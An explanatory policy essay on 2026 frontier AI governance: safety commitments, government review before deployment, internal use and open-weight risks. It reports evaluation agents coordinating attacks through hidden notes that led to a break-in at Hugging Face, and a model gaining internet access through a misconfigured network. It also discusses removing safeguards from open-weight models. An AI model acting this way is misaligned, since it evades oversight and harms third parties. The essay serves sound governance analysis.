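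Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind, and a model's skill at hacking or weapons design does not trigger a delay by itself. The July revision narrowed the trigger a little further by excluding cases where AI is doing much of the research but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic does promise to keep its ASL-3 protections or better, to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

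Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

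To illustrate the argument, suppose two developers each have a model that failed its test. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both release, each loses 2 to accidents. If only one releases, it gains 10 and the other loses 8. Each developer is better off releasing whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer that neither released. A developer that had promised on its own to hold back would lose 8 without stopping its rival. The argument is much weaker for a developer with a clear lead, because its rivals have nothing comparable to release, and Anthropic kept a commitment to delay for that case. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

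The problem was foreseeable, and earlier versions of the policy had allowed for it. The 2023 version provided for loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any leading rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. By 2026 the whole promise depended on whether the competition allowed Anthropic to keep it.

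The timing closely fits the worked example. On 10 February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which would have brought further duties under the old policy. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day staff began using Mythos Preview. The dates show that Anthropic reconsidered its promise when keeping it had begun to look burdensome, but not that Mythos Preview prompted the new policy, since a complete rewrite must have been under way for some time.

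People disagree about how firm the promise ever was. The LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that Anthropic had made it easy to get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly that more than a dozen times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable itself. But a promise can do some good before anyone has to keep it. Mowshowitz also credits the old policy with modestly stronger safeguards and with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

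Anthropic has since shown restraint anyway. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its next leading model to improve protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have valued the caution or taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the model was. Either way, the company seems to have lost less from this short delay than the 10 in the example, though six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than shelving a model for good.

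### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

OpenAI wrote an exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the 2023 version, which Karnofsky quotes, the company could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version kept the duty to halt at the Critical level but added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the danger to the world, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it.

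Before OpenAI adjusts its requirements, it must confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's requirements therefore stand until it can point to what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic's commitment to delay does not begin until Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals. This makes OpenAI's promise stronger when nobody knows much about the competition. In both cases, the company that judges the evidence also wants to release the model.

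### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page document. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should do the same. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

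The accord has no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

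The accord originally had no dates either, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If Anthropic releases its delayed model in early January, it could reach customers before the standards are due.

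Unlike an if-then commitment, the accord names no capability at which a company must stop. If an auditor found a company's monitoring useless, the company would be obliged to its own board to improve it. This makes the accord easier to keep than Anthropic's original promise, so companies have less reason to break it. It also means the accord would not stop a developer with all four layers in place from releasing a dangerous model.

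### Ways to make a broken promise expensive

Developers and governments have four main ways to ensure that a developer would lose more by breaking a promise than it would gain from the release. They differ most in who can excuse the developer from its promise.

| Device | What makes a breach costly | Who can let the developer off |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Fines or a ban on sales | The legislature, or a regulator that does not enforce it |
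| Contract | Damages or a lost deposit | The other party to the contract |
| Veto | The developer cannot proceed without consent | Whoever holds the veto, or can replace the holder |
| Mutual verification | Rivals see the breach and stop holding back too | All the rivals together |

Laws can require companies to follow their own safety frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund discuss these frameworks as a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the income from a leading model. The developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so the law enforces only the latest version.

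A law that set the conditions would be harder to escape, and it would also bind domestic rivals, which answers much of Anthropic's objection to stopping alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for such a law in the United States, with compulsory risk assessments and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over their own improvement. Amodei still regards a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, a worry that a national law cannot remove.

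Contracts are quicker to arrange, but the parties can renegotiate them. Suppose releasing a failed model would earn a developer 10, and the developer agrees to pay an investor 11 if it ever does so. Releasing would then lose money. But once a model has failed, the developer can offer the investor 5 to cancel the agreement, which leaves both of them 5 better off. The people the model might harm have no say in this. A contract is therefore a reliable restraint only if the other party would itself suffer from the release, or if the parties cannot change the terms.

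A veto avoids the problem of setting the right price if its holder gains nothing from the release. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board must consult the Trust before changing the scaling policy but does not need its agreement. However, both the board and the Trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from rivals' models. These reports do not accompany each release, so the Trust's approval might come after customers already have the model. The reports' outside reviewers may publish their disagreement but have no veto.

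Mutual verification is the only one of the four that directly addresses rivals in different countries. In the example with two developers, each would hold back if it could be sure that the other was holding back too, and that it could respond in time if the other stopped. Arms treaties have worked this way. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions for delaying apply. Methods like those of Baker and colleagues, which could let rivals inspect each other's computing, might therefore strengthen Anthropic's existing promise without changing its wording. These methods would have to be ready before the dangerous models are, because a developer that has just built one has little reason to let inspectors in.

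### The case for keeping promises flexible

A developer that makes a commitment before it knows enough may commit to the wrong action. Anthropic's early policy required a full set of tests every three months. The company found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones, and in 2024 it changed the interval to six months. It admitted at the same time that it had finished one round three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of its tests. It had also planned to require stricter protection once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive without human help, but later decided that this level didn't warrant it. Such mistakes are likely in a field this new. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends that companies publish imperfect risk rules early and improve them through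 use, much as they do with products.

New knowledge can change whether a developer should keep a promise to shelve any model that fails a test. Suppose that half of the models that fail are dangerous, that releasing a dangerous one would do harm of 40, and that releasing any model brings a benefit of 10. Releasing a failed model then has an expected value of 10 − 20 = −10, so the developer should shelve it. If better research shows that only a tenth are dangerous, the expected value is 10 − 4 = 6, and keeping the promise would waste a useful model. But a developer that collects the benefit and bears none of the harm would want to release the model in both cases, so its wish to revise the promise is not evidence that the research has changed.

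The same doubt arises when a whole field revises its standards. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines the tripwires that careful people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that deceives its developers or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done or nearly done these things, and the post concludes that companies should pause. No promise has been broken, because nobody made these commitments in 2020. Researchers may have learned that such behaviour is less dangerous in today's models than it once sounded, or they may have got used to it. If people had written down tripwires and their reasons in 2020, it would be easier to tell which.

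Developers can keep some flexibility by fixing the rules for revision in advance. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic policy rules should take effect only after a delay, such as two years, so that a government could not change a rule to suit its current situation. A developer could similarly promise that looser rules will apply only after a notice period, or only to models whose training has not begun, while stricter rules apply at once. If competition would reduce the value of releasing a failed model from 10 to 5 within six months, a six-month notice period also halves the temptation, so a penalty of 6 is enough to make the developer keep its promise.

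Anthropic's present rules for revision are weaker than this. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. It explains each change and keeps the old versions online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does the same for its safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system that could get round Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme. Anthropic met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Such records let outsiders see when a company has lowered its standards, but they do not give anyone time to object before the change takes effect.

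A notice period could be dangerous in a real emergency, for instance if a developer needed a powerful model to defend hospitals against an attack by a hostile state. Kydland and Prescott allowed for emergencies too. The developer could agree in advance that someone with nothing to gain from the release must confirm the emergency. Otherwise, the developer could treat a rival's successful launch as an emergency.

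## Review before a model is put to use

Most AI companies judge for themselves whether they have kept their safety promises. In a review before use, an outside party, such as a government agency, examines the model and may be able to delay it or restrict who gets it. The review can happen before the developer's own staff use the model or before its public release. These two points were at least six weeks apart for Mythos Preview, though people often treat them as one. If a developer keeps a model to itself, only the first point applies.

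### Harms that come before release

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that tests before public release come too late for some of the worst dangers. Such tests suit cars, toys and medicines, because these products mainly endanger the people who buy them. According to METR, a powerful model can harm the public while it is still on its developer's computers, because someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or it might pursue goals that nobody intended.

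Model weights can be stolen as soon as training has produced them. METR points out that training is much harder to reverse than use. Withdrawing a model from customers or staff ends the risks of that use, but the weights can still be stolen. Even a review before internal deployment comes too late to ensure that the weights are protected from the start, although the developer can use its results to decide how closely to guard them. Security has to be in place before the training run.

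Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, gives two reasons to doubt that AI companies are secure against theft. One security company reports that its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to break into the systems Anthropic uses to run its business, and prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room for executives. Kornbluh does not report that anyone stole weights in either case, but METR also worries about the theft of research secrets, which would help a rival build its own model.

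A review before internal deployment could do more about misuse by employees than about any other danger. Reviewers could insist that the developer limit who may use the model, log how they use it, and give most staff a version with the usual safeguards. Some developers also have "helpful-only" versions, which do whatever the user asks. METR offers no example of an employee causing a catastrophe by misusing a model, so this part of its argument rests on what a few people with secret access to a very powerful model could do.

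There is far more evidence of models misbehaving before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI researchers traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when AI agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents came to use the notes as a kind of message board, sharing partial attacks and dividing up the work. In September, another internal OpenAI model used a badly configured network to gain limited internet access, according to Lorica (2026) in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*.

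A review before release could not have prevented either incident. Even a review before internal deployment might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents were taking part in a test. Reviewers have to run a model to find out whether it is safe, so they need a sealed environment before the first test.

### What a release review can still do

METR accepts that release tests prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime or large numbers of people learning how to make weapons of mass destruction. It calls these tests probably necessary, but not sufficient.

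A reviewer can limit who gets the model, require better safeguards, delay the launch or refuse it. Developers have already done all of these things. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking skills and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has delayed its next leading model by six weeks. These steps are therefore still possible after a model exists, as long as the developer controls the weights.

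OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would require CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

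In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) judges that publicity and the threat of lawsuits would be workable for most risks. They are weakest for catastrophes, because a court cannot undo one. Khan also sees a legitimate reason for OpenAI's design: it avoids making one government office the censor of every new model. The case for a power to block models is therefore strongest if the government can use it only against a narrow class of extreme dangers.

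### American reviews in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directed officials to create a classified test of models' hacking skill. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. A rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the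 industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Yet that month the government showed it could hold up a model without a licensing law. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy nonprofit, the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6. Such informal pressure can work quickly, but developers have no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal.

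On 4 August officials presented the voluntary framework to leading AI companies at the White House but did not publish it. In SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that the text was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it.

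Outsiders know about the framework from press reports and people familiar with the briefing. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though officials have not clearly defined either condition. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days of review by a mixed group of administration officials. The government reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints. Reviewers therefore see roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards, but have little time to ask for changes. The developer's staff may also have been using the model for weeks by then.

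The framework may still restrict internal use during the review, when the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. Taking part is voluntary, so a company that relies on the model for its research has a reason to submit it late or not at all.

Some members of Congress wanted a compulsory system. In July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass a newer bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Any senator can block such a request by objecting, and Senator Ted Cruz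 did, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026).

The newer bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of differing state laws. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, replied that companies approaching enormous stock market launches could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

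Some Republicans also favour compulsory tests. Senator Josh Hawley endorsed them in a newspaper article that day. His bill from a year earlier would have had the Energy Department test the most powerful systems and fined developers at least $1 million a day if they did not comply, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate draft by Senate negotiators would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. But bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

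| Arrangement | Who reviews | When | For how long | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May agreements | CAISI | Before and after release | No fixed period reported | None reported |
| June order | Federal agencies; the NSA's director decides which models count | Before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | None; the scheme is voluntary |
| August framework | A mixed group of officials | Close to launch | Up to 30 days | None reported; the scheme is voluntary |
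| September bill, blocked | AI Safety Board | Before release | Access at least 45 days ahead | Enforceable standards, but no veto over single models reported |

The last three arrangements set the date reviewers receive a model by counting back from its release. Mythos Preview shows that this date can have little to do with when internal use begins. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February, and the company announced its partner programme on 7 April. If the partners' access had begun that day and counted as a release, reviewers would have received the model on the following dates.

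| Access before release | Reviewers receive the model | Compared with internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as some in the industry wanted | 24 March | 28 days after it began |
| 30 days, the June order's maximum | 8 March | 12 days after it began |
| 45 days, as in Warner's bill | 21 February | 3 days before it began |
| 90 days, the rejected draft's maximum | 7 January | 48 days before it began |

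Even under the two longer periods, which seem to put the review before internal use, Anthropic could have let its staff start using the model on 24 February, submitted it later and postponed the launch. To protect against harm from internal use, a law has to count the review period back from the first day of internal use.

### A model that is never sold

Suppose a developer trains a model that doubles the speed of its AI research, and decides never to sell it. After six months, the company has done a year's worth of research. Such a doubling is plausible because Kornbluh reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is doing more of the work.

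This model would never have to go through any of the release reviews. The June order lets developers ask whether a model still under development is covered, but does not require developers to ask. If the company later sells a successor, reviewers can test it without learning how much of it the earlier model designed.

In a September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included ARI asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would cover internal use, but they differ in what triggers a review.

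As Kornbluh describes it, a bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-chosen testers check a model before its release or "broad internal use". This would cover an unsold model if most of the company's staff used it. Much would depend on how "broad" is defined, because a research team of twenty might gain most of the model's benefit without reaching any threshold based on the number of users.

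Another proposal would require developers to evaluate a model before using it to build its successor, however few people were involved. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, finds this more practical than a ban on AI systems improving themselves. But he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. It is also unclear when a model starts to build its successor. An engineer may ask it to tidy up some training software, then let it run experiments, and later let it choose which results to pursue.

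Even with a clear starting point, reviewers need to know what counts as failing. The developer wants the model because it is good at research, so a high score for research skill is a reason to refuse it only if the aim is to slow progress. Reviewers could instead check whether the model sabotages experiments or evades monitoring, and whether staff can still understand its work. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement or loss of control, so the first reviewers would rely heavily on judgement.

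Some reformers would require three to nine months of public use before a developer could use a model for internal research. This is the strictest rule for a model that is never sold, since the developer could never use it for research. But a company that badly wanted to do so would then have a reason to release the model, even if it was dangerously good at hacking. Lorica also doubts that public use would reveal the dangers of connecting a model to a company's research tools and training systems, since customers don't have access to those.

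Continuous oversight can begin without a release or a particular use to trigger it. A report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposes that state-licensed auditors continuously monitor the largest developers. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue for constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify and audit. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's stated purpose also covers development and deployment (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

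Auditors could find the unsold model without waiting for the company to announce it, but someone would still need the power to act on what they found. The Californian report would let the state order developers to shut down a dangerous model, and would make them prove that they can. Under OpenAI's weaker proposal, independent assessors would periodically examine highly capable internal deployments and report to CAISI, which could not order the company to stop.

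ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would start by having developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research, and report any material change within four business days. If the company in the example started using its model just after a quarterly report and did not consider the change material, the government might not find out for three months. By then the company would have done six months' worth of research. The four-day rule would shorten the delay to about a week if the company admitted that the change was material.

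Senator Mark Kelly has proposed hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory must contain a dangerous germ whether or not it plans to sell anything, and METR also uses the comparison with laboratories to argue for early security at AI companies. If Kelly's safeguards applied as soon as a developer had a model, they would also cover models that aren't for sale.

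A government that discovers the unsold model late can still reduce some of the risks of its internal use. METR says that stopping internal use ends those risks. This is true of misuse by staff but only partly true of research, because the company keeps whatever it has learned and may already have trained a successor. A review of research use therefore achieves less with each month of delay, but it can still slow later research.

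### Secrets, scarce experts and smaller developers

Developers worry that reviewers will leak their trade secrets. The June order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and limits on how the government may use what it receives. Warner's July bill carries a greater risk, because giving the weights to the NSA creates another copy that someone could steal. Reviewers could reduce that risk by testing the model on the developer's servers. Or they could use confidential computing, which can let them see only the result of a test and which the UK AI Security Institute has tried.

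Secrecy can also protect a company from scrutiny. OpenAI's proposal would let developers remove trade secrets and proprietary information from their public reports, and Khan thinks these categories are broad enough to cover almost anything. She proposes that developers file a complete copy with a regulator and that someone other than the developer settle disputes about what to publish. This seems a fair compromise, since a regulator may need details of a training method that most of the public does not.

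Kornbluh puts the testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. A draft House bill implies about $100 million, according to Khan. The shortage of experts is harder to solve, and Khan considers competing with the industry for staff a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. Many of the people able to test leading models have worked for the companies that make them, so the government would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

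What happens when reviewers fall behind therefore matters. Suppose an agency needs its whole team for 30 days to review one model, and three developers submit models on the same day. If developers may release their models after a 30-day deadline, two reach the public unreviewed. If they must wait their turn, the last review finishes 60 days late. Khan suggests a limited extension as a compromise. With an extra 30 days, only one model would go unreviewed, and no developer would wait more than 60 days in all.

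Private testers could add capacity, but Lorica warns that they could repeat the failure of credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to shaky investments before the financial crisis while the banks selling those investments paid their fees. If the government assigned the testers, as Beyer and Jacobs propose, developers at least couldn't choose the most lenient ones. Khan questions whether a private testing industry is necessary when there are only about five leading developers, and thinks the government might do the work sooner and more independently.

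That small number is also the best reply to the complaint that reviews burden startups, since most startups will never train a leading model. Reviews could still burden one that does. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and says their effect on competition depends on where the threshold lies and who pays. Warner's July bill set a broad threshold. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) covers any model that shows, "or could be modified to exhibit", a high level of skill at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A small company's downloadable model might therefore be covered because of how someone else could modify it.

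The August framework apparently avoids this by leaving out open-weight models, but Nolan found that some of their developers were unhappy about that too. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Leaving out open-weight models also exempts the Chinese ones that worry the US government most. The government could hardly make a Chinese company submit a model for review, but by exempting American open-weight models it gives up the last review that could still end in a refusal.

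## When model weights are published or stolen

Because the August framework leaves out open-weight models, their developers decide alone whether to publish them. Publishing the weights ends the developer's control over the model. Theft ends it just as completely, although it may give only one group access to the model.

### What the developer can no longer do

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and downloads later exceeded 3 million a month. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but existing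 copies would have kept working.

The developer of a hosted model can log every request, screen it with a separate filter and ban the account it came from. It can also quickly replace the model for every user. A downloaded model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer loses all these powers over that copy.

Safety training changes a model's weights, so a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests still refuses them after someone downloads it. But users can remove ordinary safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can publish an altered version for others to run, so those users don't need to know how to remove the safeguards themselves. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open release but is frank that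 it reduces control over the model.

| Measure | What happens once outsiders have the weights |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, filters on the developer's servers, account bans | They expire for every outside copy |
| Corrected versions | They weaken, because users can keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | It expires, though websites can still delete the copies they host |
| Training the model to refuse | It weakens, because users can undo it |
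| Licence terms | They weaken, because many users are hard to identify or sue |
| Filtering the training data | It holds until someone teaches the model what it missed |
| Monitoring of large data centres | It holds for uses that need many chips |

Tse and colleagues regard the websites that distribute models, and the companies that run them for others, as the main remaining points of control. Bengio and colleagues agree that deleting a model from such sites significantly hinders casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. For the same reason, a legal power to order a recall is no use against copies that nobody can find. Licences have a poor record too. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, yet *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that they were used for Chinese military purposes.

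Meta had already found it hard to share weights with only some people. In February 2023, it offered the weights of its new language model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them through peer-to-peer networks. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

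### Why security cannot wait until the model is finished

Meta was already sending out LLaMA's weights itself, so the leak did not require a break-in. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This is only mildly reassuring, since a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may never notice.

A model's weights are worth stealing well before training ends. Early checkpoints are of limited use to a thief, who would have to pay for the rest of the training. A checkpoint from late in pre-training may need only some comparatively cheap post-training to become dangerous. It may also lack the finished model's safeguards, because developers usually wait until post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

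Security added after a theft cannot recover the stolen copy. A limit on outgoing traffic, for example, only slows thefts that happen after it takes effect. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy. A limit of one megabit per second extends that to about three months, which gives security staff time to notice.

Some of the necessary work also takes far longer than a training run. Bengio and colleagues expect that developers could make certain improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. If that work takes three years and a run takes four months, a developer must start at least two years and eight months before the run begins to protect even the finished model. Companies may also need help from governments, which have secret intelligence about the most capable attackers.

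Theft can be more or less harmful than publication, depending on the thief. The most capable models are usually closed, so a thief may gain a capability that no downloadable model offers, while defenders have no copy to study. But a state that steals a model may guard it closely, whereas publication makes it available to every criminal group at once.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

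Most safeguards fail after release because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. If the model never learned it, an attacker has to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

The filter was meant to keep the models from learning much about biology that could help someone make a weapon. It flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from research on such topics. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of those in the main part of training and 9 per cent in a final phase. A milder version used a small classifier to recover harmless documents in the final phase, which nearly halved the number removed there. The two-stage filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

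O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with questions on related but fairly harmless science. The filtered models did far worse on these than a model trained on unfiltered data, and about as well on tests of unrelated skills. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

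The protection failed when the team supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics stopped the models from using the passages, but no combination of defences held against an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the text can also read it without an AI model. However, a novice may need help to understand and apply it.

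300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. Each attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can do that can probably do more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain. The harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to produce. Filtering may therefore stop a novice but not a state. But a state or a skilled team could also publish its retrained copy, which a novice could then use without doing the retraining.

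It is unclear how well these results apply to leading models, which are much larger and reason far better. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted skill more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion weights. A model that reasons well might also infer some of the information its developer removed from the training data. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, removed data on certain viruses before publishing the models, but nobody had tested how durable that protection was.

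Developers might get more protection by suppressing dangerous knowledge during pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text and regularly added steps that made them worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical research as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with a billion weights, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone.

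Filtering suits dangers that depend on specific facts, such as laboratory procedures. It is much less promising for hacking, where Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open problem. Developers would not want to leave out the training in coding and reasoning that apparently gave Mythos Preview its hacking skill.

A developer that hosts its models could train both a filtered model and a complete one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering the filtered model to the public and the complete one to trusted users. The developer would still have to guard the complete model against theft.

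### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release

A developer thinking of publishing a model needs to know what others could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find this out for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI trained one version to stop refusing requests, then trained versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not have trained such a model from scratch.

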